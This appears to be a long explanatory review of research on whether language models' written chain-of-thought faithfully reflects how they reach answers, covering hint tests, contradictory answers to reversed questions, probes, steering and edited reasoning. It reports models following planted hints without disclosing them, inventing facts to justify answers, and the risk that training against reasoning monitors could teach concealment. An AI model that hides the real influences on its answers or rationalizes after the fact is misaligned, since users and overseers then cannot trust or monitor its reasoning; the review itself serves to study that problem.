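Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on twelve reasoning models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that define a trained model. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as disclosing the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model used made little difference to its rate.

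R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's 39%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge had a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. The last possibility matters because Young also scored the same responses with a program that searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and passed the remaining responses to a panel of three models.

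| Type of hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata with the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models disclosed the professor's opinion more often than any other hint according to the phrase search, but second least often according to Sonnet. The phrase search counts any mention of a hint, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor thinks C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C from the facts of the question has mentioned the hint without giving it as a reason. For this reason, Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that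 a single figure such as 39% is not an objective property of a model.

How often researchers find the hint mentioned also depends on where they look. A rough keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it, including parts nobody would want to suppress. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

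The most recent results come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, who tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it usually or at least half the time answered correctly. All eleven still followed simple hints more often than they chose the same option without one. GPT-5.5 left out the hint most often when it followed one. (Companies often show outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary may drop a mention that was there.)

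Dhoot and colleagues measure how often a model follows a hint separately from how often its explanation omits a hint it followed. The two rates did not rise together. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but ranked in the middle for omitting them, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often.

A measure that combines how often a model follows a hint with how often its explanation then omits the hint can improve even as the explanations become less faithful. Suppose an old model follows the hint on 40 of 100 questions and fails to mention it on 20 of those, while a new model follows it on 10 and fails to mention it on 8. The number of questions with an unmentioned influence falls from 20 to 8, but only because the new model follows the hint less often. When it does follow the hint, its explanation omits it 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the old model.

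Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After training on example responses, the model followed hints most often and was most likely to acknowledge it. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was deferring to the hint. The next stage trained it on comparisons between better and worse responses. It then followed hints less often, but when it did follow them, it more often failed to mention them. In these responses, the researchers found the model reworking its argument to reach the hinted answer and presenting the result as its own insight. A final stage of training reduced hint-following again but did not make the model more likely to acknowledge it. The researchers studied only one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

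### The same answer to opposite questions

A critic could object that planted hints are unrealistic, because exams don't normally include the answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, planted none. They asked fifteen models pairs of questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and whether the second came out later than the first. They removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could make sense, which left 4,834 pairs.

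For example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

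To avoid counting random errors, Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times. They flagged a pair only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all the questions of that type, and its errors had to match that leaning. They flagged 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

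In most of the flagged pairs, the model changed its facts between the two questions. It would give a film one release date when answering the first question and another when answering the second, and each date supported the answer given. A film's date should not depend on which film the question names first if the model is using the dates to reach its answer. But a model already inclined to say yes would have to change the date to justify a yes to both questions.

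However, the order of the names might also change what the model recalls. "Did film A come out later than film B?" could lead it to recall a late date for A, and the reversed question could do the same for B. If the model then said yes to both because of those dates, its explanations would contain factual errors but still give its actual reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possibility and reply that the changes are too systematic for ordinary variation in recall. That reply is not decisive, because a question's wording could distort recall in the same direction every time.

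Pairs where the facts stay the same and only the argument changes are better evidence, because differences in what the model recalls cannot explain them. They made up 18% of flagged pairs for the typical model. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the leaning in models' activations before the reasoning began. Some of the rarest cases may still be due to unclear questions, since the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous despite their filter, more than the share they flagged for R1 or Claude.

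Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a larger thinking budget slightly increased the number of flagged pairs. With a small budget, it declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once because it lacked information. With the largest budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the model invented facts to support a yes or a no on some of the questions it had previously declined.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at competition mathematics, where a right answer can come with an argument that doesn't support it. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. The conclusion was correct, but the text contains no such examination. The same model classed the step as invalid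 when the researchers presented it in a separate conversation.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which researchers removed pieces of evidence from what a model read before predicting an event. This moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same evidence.

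### Leaving out a cause and inventing a reason

When a hint changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out a cause. The stated reasons may still have helped produce the answer, just as the finer knit may have influenced the stocking shopper's choice. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is C could make a model more likely to recall facts that support C, and those facts could then lead it to answer C.

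*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues that hints in these experiments usually work by nudging the many small choices a model makes as it writes, such as which fact to bring up and whether to question the last step. It suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a particular sentence from 5% to 10%, and that many such nudges together can change the answer. The model has little reason to mention the hint, because writing "the professor said C" rarely helps it work anything out.

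To test this, they used a small reasoning model and a professor's hint that favoured a wrong answer. They collected explanations that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each explanation into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and let the model continue. In their illustration, the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with no copied text and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences. The model generally gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences.

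The hint was absent from the new prompt, so the copied sentences must have caused the change in answers. But this shows only that the text can persuade a model that hasn't seen the hint, just as a lawyer's closing speech can persuade a jury even though the lawyer knew which side to argue before writing it. The gradual rise is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen explanations that ended in the wrong answer. The first half of any argument for C tends to lead to C, whether or not a hint prompted the argument.

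Bogdan and colleagues also found that the sentences that did most to move the model towards the hinted answer tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely. We would expect this if the hint influenced the answer through the text. It doesn't rule out a second, more direct effect, since the original model could still see the hint when it finished writing.

They found a similar pattern in a job application task where no answer was planted in the prompt. A candidate's ethnicity or gender affected how often the model wrote that the candidate was too senior for the role, and how often it then added that seniority could be an advantage. These remarks affected the final evaluation. "Too senior" may therefore have been a real reason for rejecting someone, but the model would have been less likely to give it if the candidate had belonged to another group.

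In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hint changed the answers of three small models. They told each model that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was X, and ran each question hundreds of times. On average, the hint multiplied the odds of X (its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers) by about the same factor whether the model had been unlikely or likely to choose X beforehand. If the factor were three, for example, a 10% chance would become 25%, and a 50% chance would become 75%.

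Unlike the model tested, a model that copied the hint on 30% of runs and ignored it on the rest would see the odds of the hinted answer rise more than fivefold from a starting chance of 10%, but only about one and a half times from 90%. So the hint seems to act more like a weight added to the model's existing leaning than like an instruction it follows only on some runs. Guo and colleagues counted only final answers, so the weight could be added over many steps or all at once at the end.

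The models did not weigh sources sensibly, although it would be reasonable to treat a professor's opinion as evidence. The dog's opinion had almost as much effect as a friend's. Two of the models also moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt stated that its source was never right.

If hints do work by nudging, reading an explanation carefully may not be enough to detect a hint. Bogdan and colleagues informally asked other models to find the flaw in hinted reasoning, and even strong models that could answer the question themselves often accepted the argument. A program that only counted words did somewhat better, with an accuracy of 65% to 75%, compared with presumably about 50% for guessing. Hinted explanations contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe".

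Some researchers think that calling an explanation unfaithful because it omits a hint sets too high a standard. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people's explanations also leave out influences, and that listing them all could take an enormous number of words. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, call such an explanation incomplete. They found that many of the explanations that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, counted as faithful by other measures.

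This is a fair point about hints in general, but how much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If someone asks why the model chose fish rather than obesity, and the hint made the difference, an explanation that omits the hint doesn't answer their question. A rejected candidate could reasonably make the same complaint about an explanation that mentions seniority but not ethnicity.

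### Clues that take working out

A model can use a clue like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. To find out what happens when a clue takes some work to use, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email exchange in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser and add four.

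METR also made guessing much harder by using difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept only problems that a model got wrong on all ten attempts, so if it got one right after seeing the clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. To test whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a clue, they asked it for the clue's answer without any working.

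METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model may have neither shown how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. The models often failed a stricter test, which required them to mention the clue, even when the clue was hard.

These results are compatible because a text can show what a model computed while giving the wrong reason for it. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model says that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This explanation passes the looser test because it contains the whole calculation, even though the dream is a false reason for doing it.

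METR then gave another model the problem and the written reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. This monitor recognized 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without them. It did nearly as well when the clue was easy and the explanation often failed to mention it. But the runs with clues used problems the first model couldn't solve, while the other runs used problems it could. Failed attempts followed by a sudden correct answer would strongly suggest a clue, and a monitor might not get such an obvious sign in other tasks.

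Without a special prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. So METR used a prompt that made it rely on them, and acknowledges that the prompt may also have made it mention the clues more often than usual.

Dhoot and colleagues found broadly the same pattern without that prompt. When a hint required calculation, most models rarely followed it without mentioning it, only slightly more often than they would have chosen the same answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints often but nearly always said so. Some models stopped following them, and the experiment can't show why. They may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or they may have begun to reason about it in writing and then decided not to use it.

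They also found that models usually wrote out the hint's calculation even when they could have done it without writing. For every combination of model and puzzle type, the model followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. This is reassuring about current models, but a model that writes out steps it doesn't need could learn to leave them out. Dhoot and colleagues warn this could happen if developers trained a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning.

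## Measurements of when a model settles on its answer

If a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning, its activations should already contain information about that answer. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small program that learns to predict the answer from the activations alone.

Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a man using his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's activations at the colon, just before the chain of thought began. A model computes in a series of stages called layers, and *x* stands for the activations at one layer.

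They did this for 500 questions and let the model finish its answers. They then averaged the recordings for the questions it had answered yes, did the same for those it had answered no, and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = *μ*yes − *μ*no

If each recording is a point in space, *w* is an arrow from the middle of the "no" points to the middle of the "yes" points. To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its activations pointed in the same direction as the arrow:

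score = cos(*x*, *w*)

The score is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite.

Researchers have to test a probe on questions it has not seen, because it can memorize its training examples. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a probe with 6.3 million parameters. It identified the answer for 96% of its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

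Cox and colleagues tested their probes on another 500 questions and reported the AUC. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" than to a randomly chosen question it answered "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average gain in accuracy from writing out the steps (percentage points) |
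|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | 9.7 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 9.4 |

The AUC is above 0.9 on most tasks but lower on logical deduction, where the models had to work out, for example, which of three books is leftmost. Cox and colleagues note that writing out the steps also helped most on this task, and infer that the models worked out those answers as they wrote.

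The accuracy figures support this less clearly than one might expect. Writing out the steps helped almost as much with sports as with logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict in advance. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from the steps (24 points) and the probe also predicted its answers best, which is possible because a model can start with a fairly good guess and still improve on it.

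Cox and colleagues also looked at which words the arrow *w* made more likely. For anachronisms, the list often included "impossible". The probe may therefore detect the concept of something impossible, such as an iPhone in 1945, rather than the answer itself. That concept is evidence for an answer, and on such an easy question it leads directly to one. The researchers think it reasonable to call such a concept the model's "pre-committed answer" when it is enough to determine the answer.

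### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, researchers add the arrow to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering:

*x̃* = *x* + α*w*

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. With α = 1, the push would move the average "no" recording exactly onto the average "yes" recording. Cox and colleagues tried strengths up to 20 in both directions on questions that the model had first answered correctly. They applied the push at every word from the start of the chain of thought to the end of the answer.

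Steering along *w* often flipped the answer. Strong enough steering in any direction might do that by confusing the model, so the researchers also steered along random directions, each the same length as *w* and at right angles to it. This flipped many answers too, at a rate that generally levelled off around 50%, about what random guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. Steering along *w* was more effective in every case, most clearly in the two largest models, where the random directions flipped fewer answers.

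After a flip, the text often went wrong in one of two ways. In some cases, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation, the model invented a fact. One model normally answered a question about a sports sentence involving Lionel Messi correctly, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the stated facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

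Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model's reasoning was still intact, since choosing a suitable false fact takes some skill. But in a random sample of 200 texts, another model labelled 108 as containing both false facts and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those facts. It labelled 47 as confabulation alone, 40 as non-entailment alone and five as sound, and it gave the same label on a second reading 81.5% of the time. The share with both faults grew as the push got stronger. Texts with both faults look more like the output of a damaged model than of one justifying an answer it had already settled on.

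They also argue that in cases like the limes, the answer must have changed by some route that bypasses the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that they were still pushing when the model wrote its final answer, so the push may simply have biased the last word. Stopping it just before the final line would help separate the two explanations.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. At the end of each option's text, models encoded a belief about whether that option was correct, and steering this belief made them invent support for the option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics.

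Cox and colleagues' five main models are small and were not trained as reasoning models. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering hardly changed its answers on any task.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

Steering can work on reasoning models, at least for some decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather or changes a device's volume. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions, When2Call and BFCL. Before the model had written a word, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three.

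Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models along the difference between their average activations when they were about to make a call and when they were not. They report that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The table gives the rates for the strongest steering.

| Model and test | Calls that steering prevented | Calls that steering induced |
|---|---|---|
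| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they pushed along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size. It flipped no decisions at all.

The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case a user said "play baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it argued that the user might be asking for the song through the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other models compared the steered responses with the originals. On When2Call, they gave the same judgment on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen, and judged that 53 of these relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes. Some of this may happen because a tool call needs values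 filled in, and a model that lacks the information has to make them up.

When steering prevented a call, the models' reasoning was more often hesitant. When asked to find a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally made the call after five sentences. Under steering, it wrote at length about whether the name of the state was also needed, then replied with a request for more information.

Qwen also has a mode in which it answers without thinking first. The strongest pushes flipped fewer of its decisions in that mode. On When2Call, they flipped 18% instead of 49% when preventing calls, and 29% instead of 62% when inducing them. If the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made, leaving it out should not have made the decision harder to flip, so the written reasoning may have helped to change the decision. However, the researchers pushed at every word, so longer texts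 also received more pushes, which could explain the difference.

### Following the answer through the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their whole chain of thought. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, most of which need only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At each point in the text, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

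- A probe read the activations up to that point. Probes that read a single word's activations did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which of the earlier words to give weight to.
- In forced answering, they cut the text off and made the model answer at once.
- A monitor, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

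On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarize this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises as the text goes on:

| Difference in slope | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
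| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A figure near zero means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as it became readable inside the model. The contrast between the two kinds of question is very large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS, whose science figure is about half its recall figure. The figures compare rates, not accuracy, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor from beginning to end would score zero, even though the answer would be easier to read inside the model than in its text throughout.

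Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it weren't. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe gave one option over 90% from the first step. When R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3, the probe at first gave the highest probability, rising to 90%, to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

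Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the switch more precisely by forcing an answer after every sentence. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁, where *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives after sentence *i*. They studied three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and kept only cases where the reasoning had greatly changed the model's confidence and the model could not answer correctly without it.

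Confidence usually rose suddenly. When gpt-oss-20b worked on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the text for Google's Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, so its position depended more on the model than on the task. Before the boundary, the models were sometimes confident in a different answer that they later dropped. Texts with such interim answers were more than twice as long as those without.

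### Hints and refusals

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models questions with a planted hint and tested how well probes could predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would switch to the hinted answer. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across three small models.

For responses that ended in the hinted answer, the researchers also tried to detect whether the model had switched to that answer or would have given it anyway. A probe that read the activations before the model wrote its first word did about as well as another model, GPT-5-nano, that read the whole chain of thought. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

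An early probe could succeed here without detecting any plan to rationalize, because a model that is unsure of the answer is probably easier to sway, and the probe might be detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on. They also found that a probe could usually tell which option the hint had favoured even when the model ignored the hint, so a model can carry information about a hint without following it.

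A model's decision to refuse a request can also be detected early in its reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four reasoning models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe trained on the activations at the first word of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only the word itself did barely better than chance.

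They then generated 32 responses to each request with thinking switched on and 32 with it off. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Three of the models became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became more inclined to refuse both, so the changes didn't amount to better judgement.

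Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To test whether a swing affected the model's decision, Ri and colleagues cut the text just before and just after it and generated 100 final responses from each version. Most swings (71% to 92%) made no statistically significant difference, and about three-quarters came when the model was already giving the same decision at least 95% of the time. Swings that did make a difference nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

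### A leaning or a decision

Being able to predict a model's answer early doesn't show that the model decided early and reasoned afterwards, because the answer can still change. R1's answer to the Python question changed after the probe had reached 90%, and the interim answers that Scalena and colleagues found also changed. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, but a misleading chain of thought usually overturned those answers.

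Experiments that compare actual answers are the best guide to how often an early leaning survives. Ri and colleagues found that most decisions to refuse come out the same with or without thinking. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 on recall questions as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut the text by 68% while R1 kept 97% of its accuracy. For these tasks, the early leaning is usually the final answer. For tool calls, the early probe matched the probe at the end of the reasoning somewhat more than 80% of the time. The remaining cases include probe errors as well as any real changes in the model's choice.

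On some tasks, early measurements reveal little about a model's final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two small Qwen models after the first step of school mathematics problems. On problems the models went on to solve, they could give the right answer at that point less than 5% of the time. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that had to choose whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations predicted the choice no better than a prediction from text alone (an AUC of about 0.63). At the end, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

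That comparison with text is a useful control, because a decision may be predictable from the request alone. A bank can guess from loan applications which ones a clerk will approve before the clerk opens them. Likewise, a probe that predicts refusals may be detecting how dangerous the request seems to the model rather than a decision to refuse. Ri and colleagues' check on the first word doesn't rule this out, because that word contains very little information about the request.

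During the reasoning, a probe may also be detecting the model's next word rather than its final answer. Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that name correctly 97% of the time, but another identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from chance. A researcher who saw a probe succeed just before the model wrote its answer could easily mistake a signal of the next word for evidence of a decision.

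Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using the kind of probe that Boppana and colleagues had used. The probe could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could read it before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting the correct answer. The two tests differed in too many other ways to tell why their results were opposite.

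The next-word problem also hardly affects probes that read the activations before the reasoning starts, as in the studies by Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the answer is usually still many words away. Forced answering avoids the problem too, but demanding an answer may make the model commit to one when it had not yet done so. The evidence is therefore more convincing when a probe and forced answering agree, as they did on the recall questions.

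Several of these studies found that information was easy to read at the start of the reasoning, harder in the middle and easy again at the end. With Qwen3-8B, for example, Mirtaheri and Belkin could identify the hinted option 99% of the time at the start and 95% at the end, but hardly better than chance in between. A model can use its activations for every earlier word, so the information doesn't have to be present at the current one. Boppana and colleagues' probes worked in the middle of the text only when they could use those earlier activations too. The drop in the middle may therefore not mean that the model sets the hint aside and returns to it.

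### Pushes the model would never give itself

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's decision or is merely correlated with it, and it does not always show an effect. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports that a probe could detect whether a model's arithmetic reasoning was correct, but that steering along the same direction brought no consistent improvement.

When steering changes a decision, it may do so by putting the model in a state it never enters on its own. The controls with unrelated directions show that the direction of steering matters, but not that its strength is realistic. Most of the highest flip rates for tool calls came at a strength of 12 or 30, although a strength of 1 covers the whole distance between the average call and the average non-call. At a strength of 4, steering flipped only 6% to 16% of Qwen's decisions. The text that follows very strong steering shows how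 a model explains an action that someone has forced on it, but not how often models explain their actions that way when nobody interferes.

A gentler test replaces a model's activations at one point with activations the model itself produced at another. When Han and colleagues did this in their puzzles, the next name the model wrote changed to the swapped-in name in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. They call the experiment exploratory, but it shows that a swap can control what a model writes next with almost no effect on its final answer.

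### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Much of the text after a commitment boundary could be checking, like going over a finished sum, which changes nothing if there is no mistake. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences there often begin with words of doubt or re-verification. They call this text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but their method partly guarantees this result. They find the boundary by looking back over the whole text for the largest rise in confidence. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest rise, and therefore the boundary, might well have come after that check.

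Boppana and colleagues' count of second thoughts has a similar weakness. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization in 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout the text, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. They take this as a sign that second thoughts reflect real uncertainty. But a text in which R1 truly changed its answer could hardly appear in the confident group, since the probe's confidence would have dropped along the way. They also looked for shifts in the probe's confidence near the second thoughts, but found no consistent pattern across models and tasks.

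Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered half the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model kept its answer 27% of the time. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer 72% of the time. The earlier text matters more, but changing the later numbers still changed a supposedly settled answer in 28% of cases, so the model must have been using the later text too. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help with a later question.

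## Experiments that alter the reasoning and watch the answer

If a model works out its answer from the steps it writes, changing a step should change the answer. Similarly, if someone changes a 3 to an 8 in a shopkeeper's written sum, the shopkeeper will charge the wrong total if they are adding up the bill on paper, but not if they already know the total and are writing out the sum only to show the customer. Researchers can run this test by editing the model's written reasoning and letting it continue from there, without looking at activations.

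Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic set out the standard versions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a model reason through questions from eight multiple-choice tests, and altered the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it short and asked for the answer at once.
- They had another model put a mistake into one step, then let the first model continue from there.
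- They replaced all of it with a row of dots.
- They reworded it.

Cutting or corrupting the text often changed the answer on algebra word problems but hardly ever did on easy science questions. The dots didn't help the model, so the benefit of reasoning did not come only from more time to compute. Rewording the text did little harm, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the phrasing. On most of the tests, larger models depended less on their text, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

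A changed answer shows that the text had an effect, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the text, or may have detected the mistake and corrected it.

### Influence and faithfulness

A chain of thought can also influence the answer without faithfully describing how the model reached it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found such cases in analytical and common-sense questions, where writing out the steps often helps little and sometimes hurts. They compared ordinary instruction-following models, reasoning models, and "distilled" models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The distilled models relied heavily on their chain of thought, while the other two often used it post-hoc.

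A model influenced by a professor's hint may write an argument that never mentions the professor. That argument still passes the test for influence if deleting it changes the answer. Conversely, an accurate account can have no influence, like the café customer's truthful remark after ordering the juice.

These experiments measure whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer. They can show that a stated step didn't affect the answer, which counts against an explanation that presents the step as necessary, but they can't show that an explanation is complete.

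### Changing one digit in an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, ran the test on three-digit additions, which a model may be able to do with or without written steps. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For 111 + 435, the working goes:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

The researchers wrote out 256 additions in this format and altered one number at a time. For example, they changed 511 to 611 in the second step, so the model read "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =" and had to supply the next number. It had used the altered number if it wrote 641, but not if it wrote 541.

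Across five steps, the model wrote the number that followed from the alteration an average of 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the sum it had just reached, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain of thought.

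That claim is stronger than the result supports. If the last sum is changed to 646, "541 + 5" still appears just before it and the original question further up, so the model could recompute 546. In the second step, the correct 511 still appears immediately before the altered 611. A model that uses the 511 still relies on the written working, even though it ignores the altered copy.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model write freely after the alteration. They labelled 60 of the continuations by hand and had another model label all 3,072.

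| What the model did after the alteration | By hand | By a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that absorbed the error and led to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

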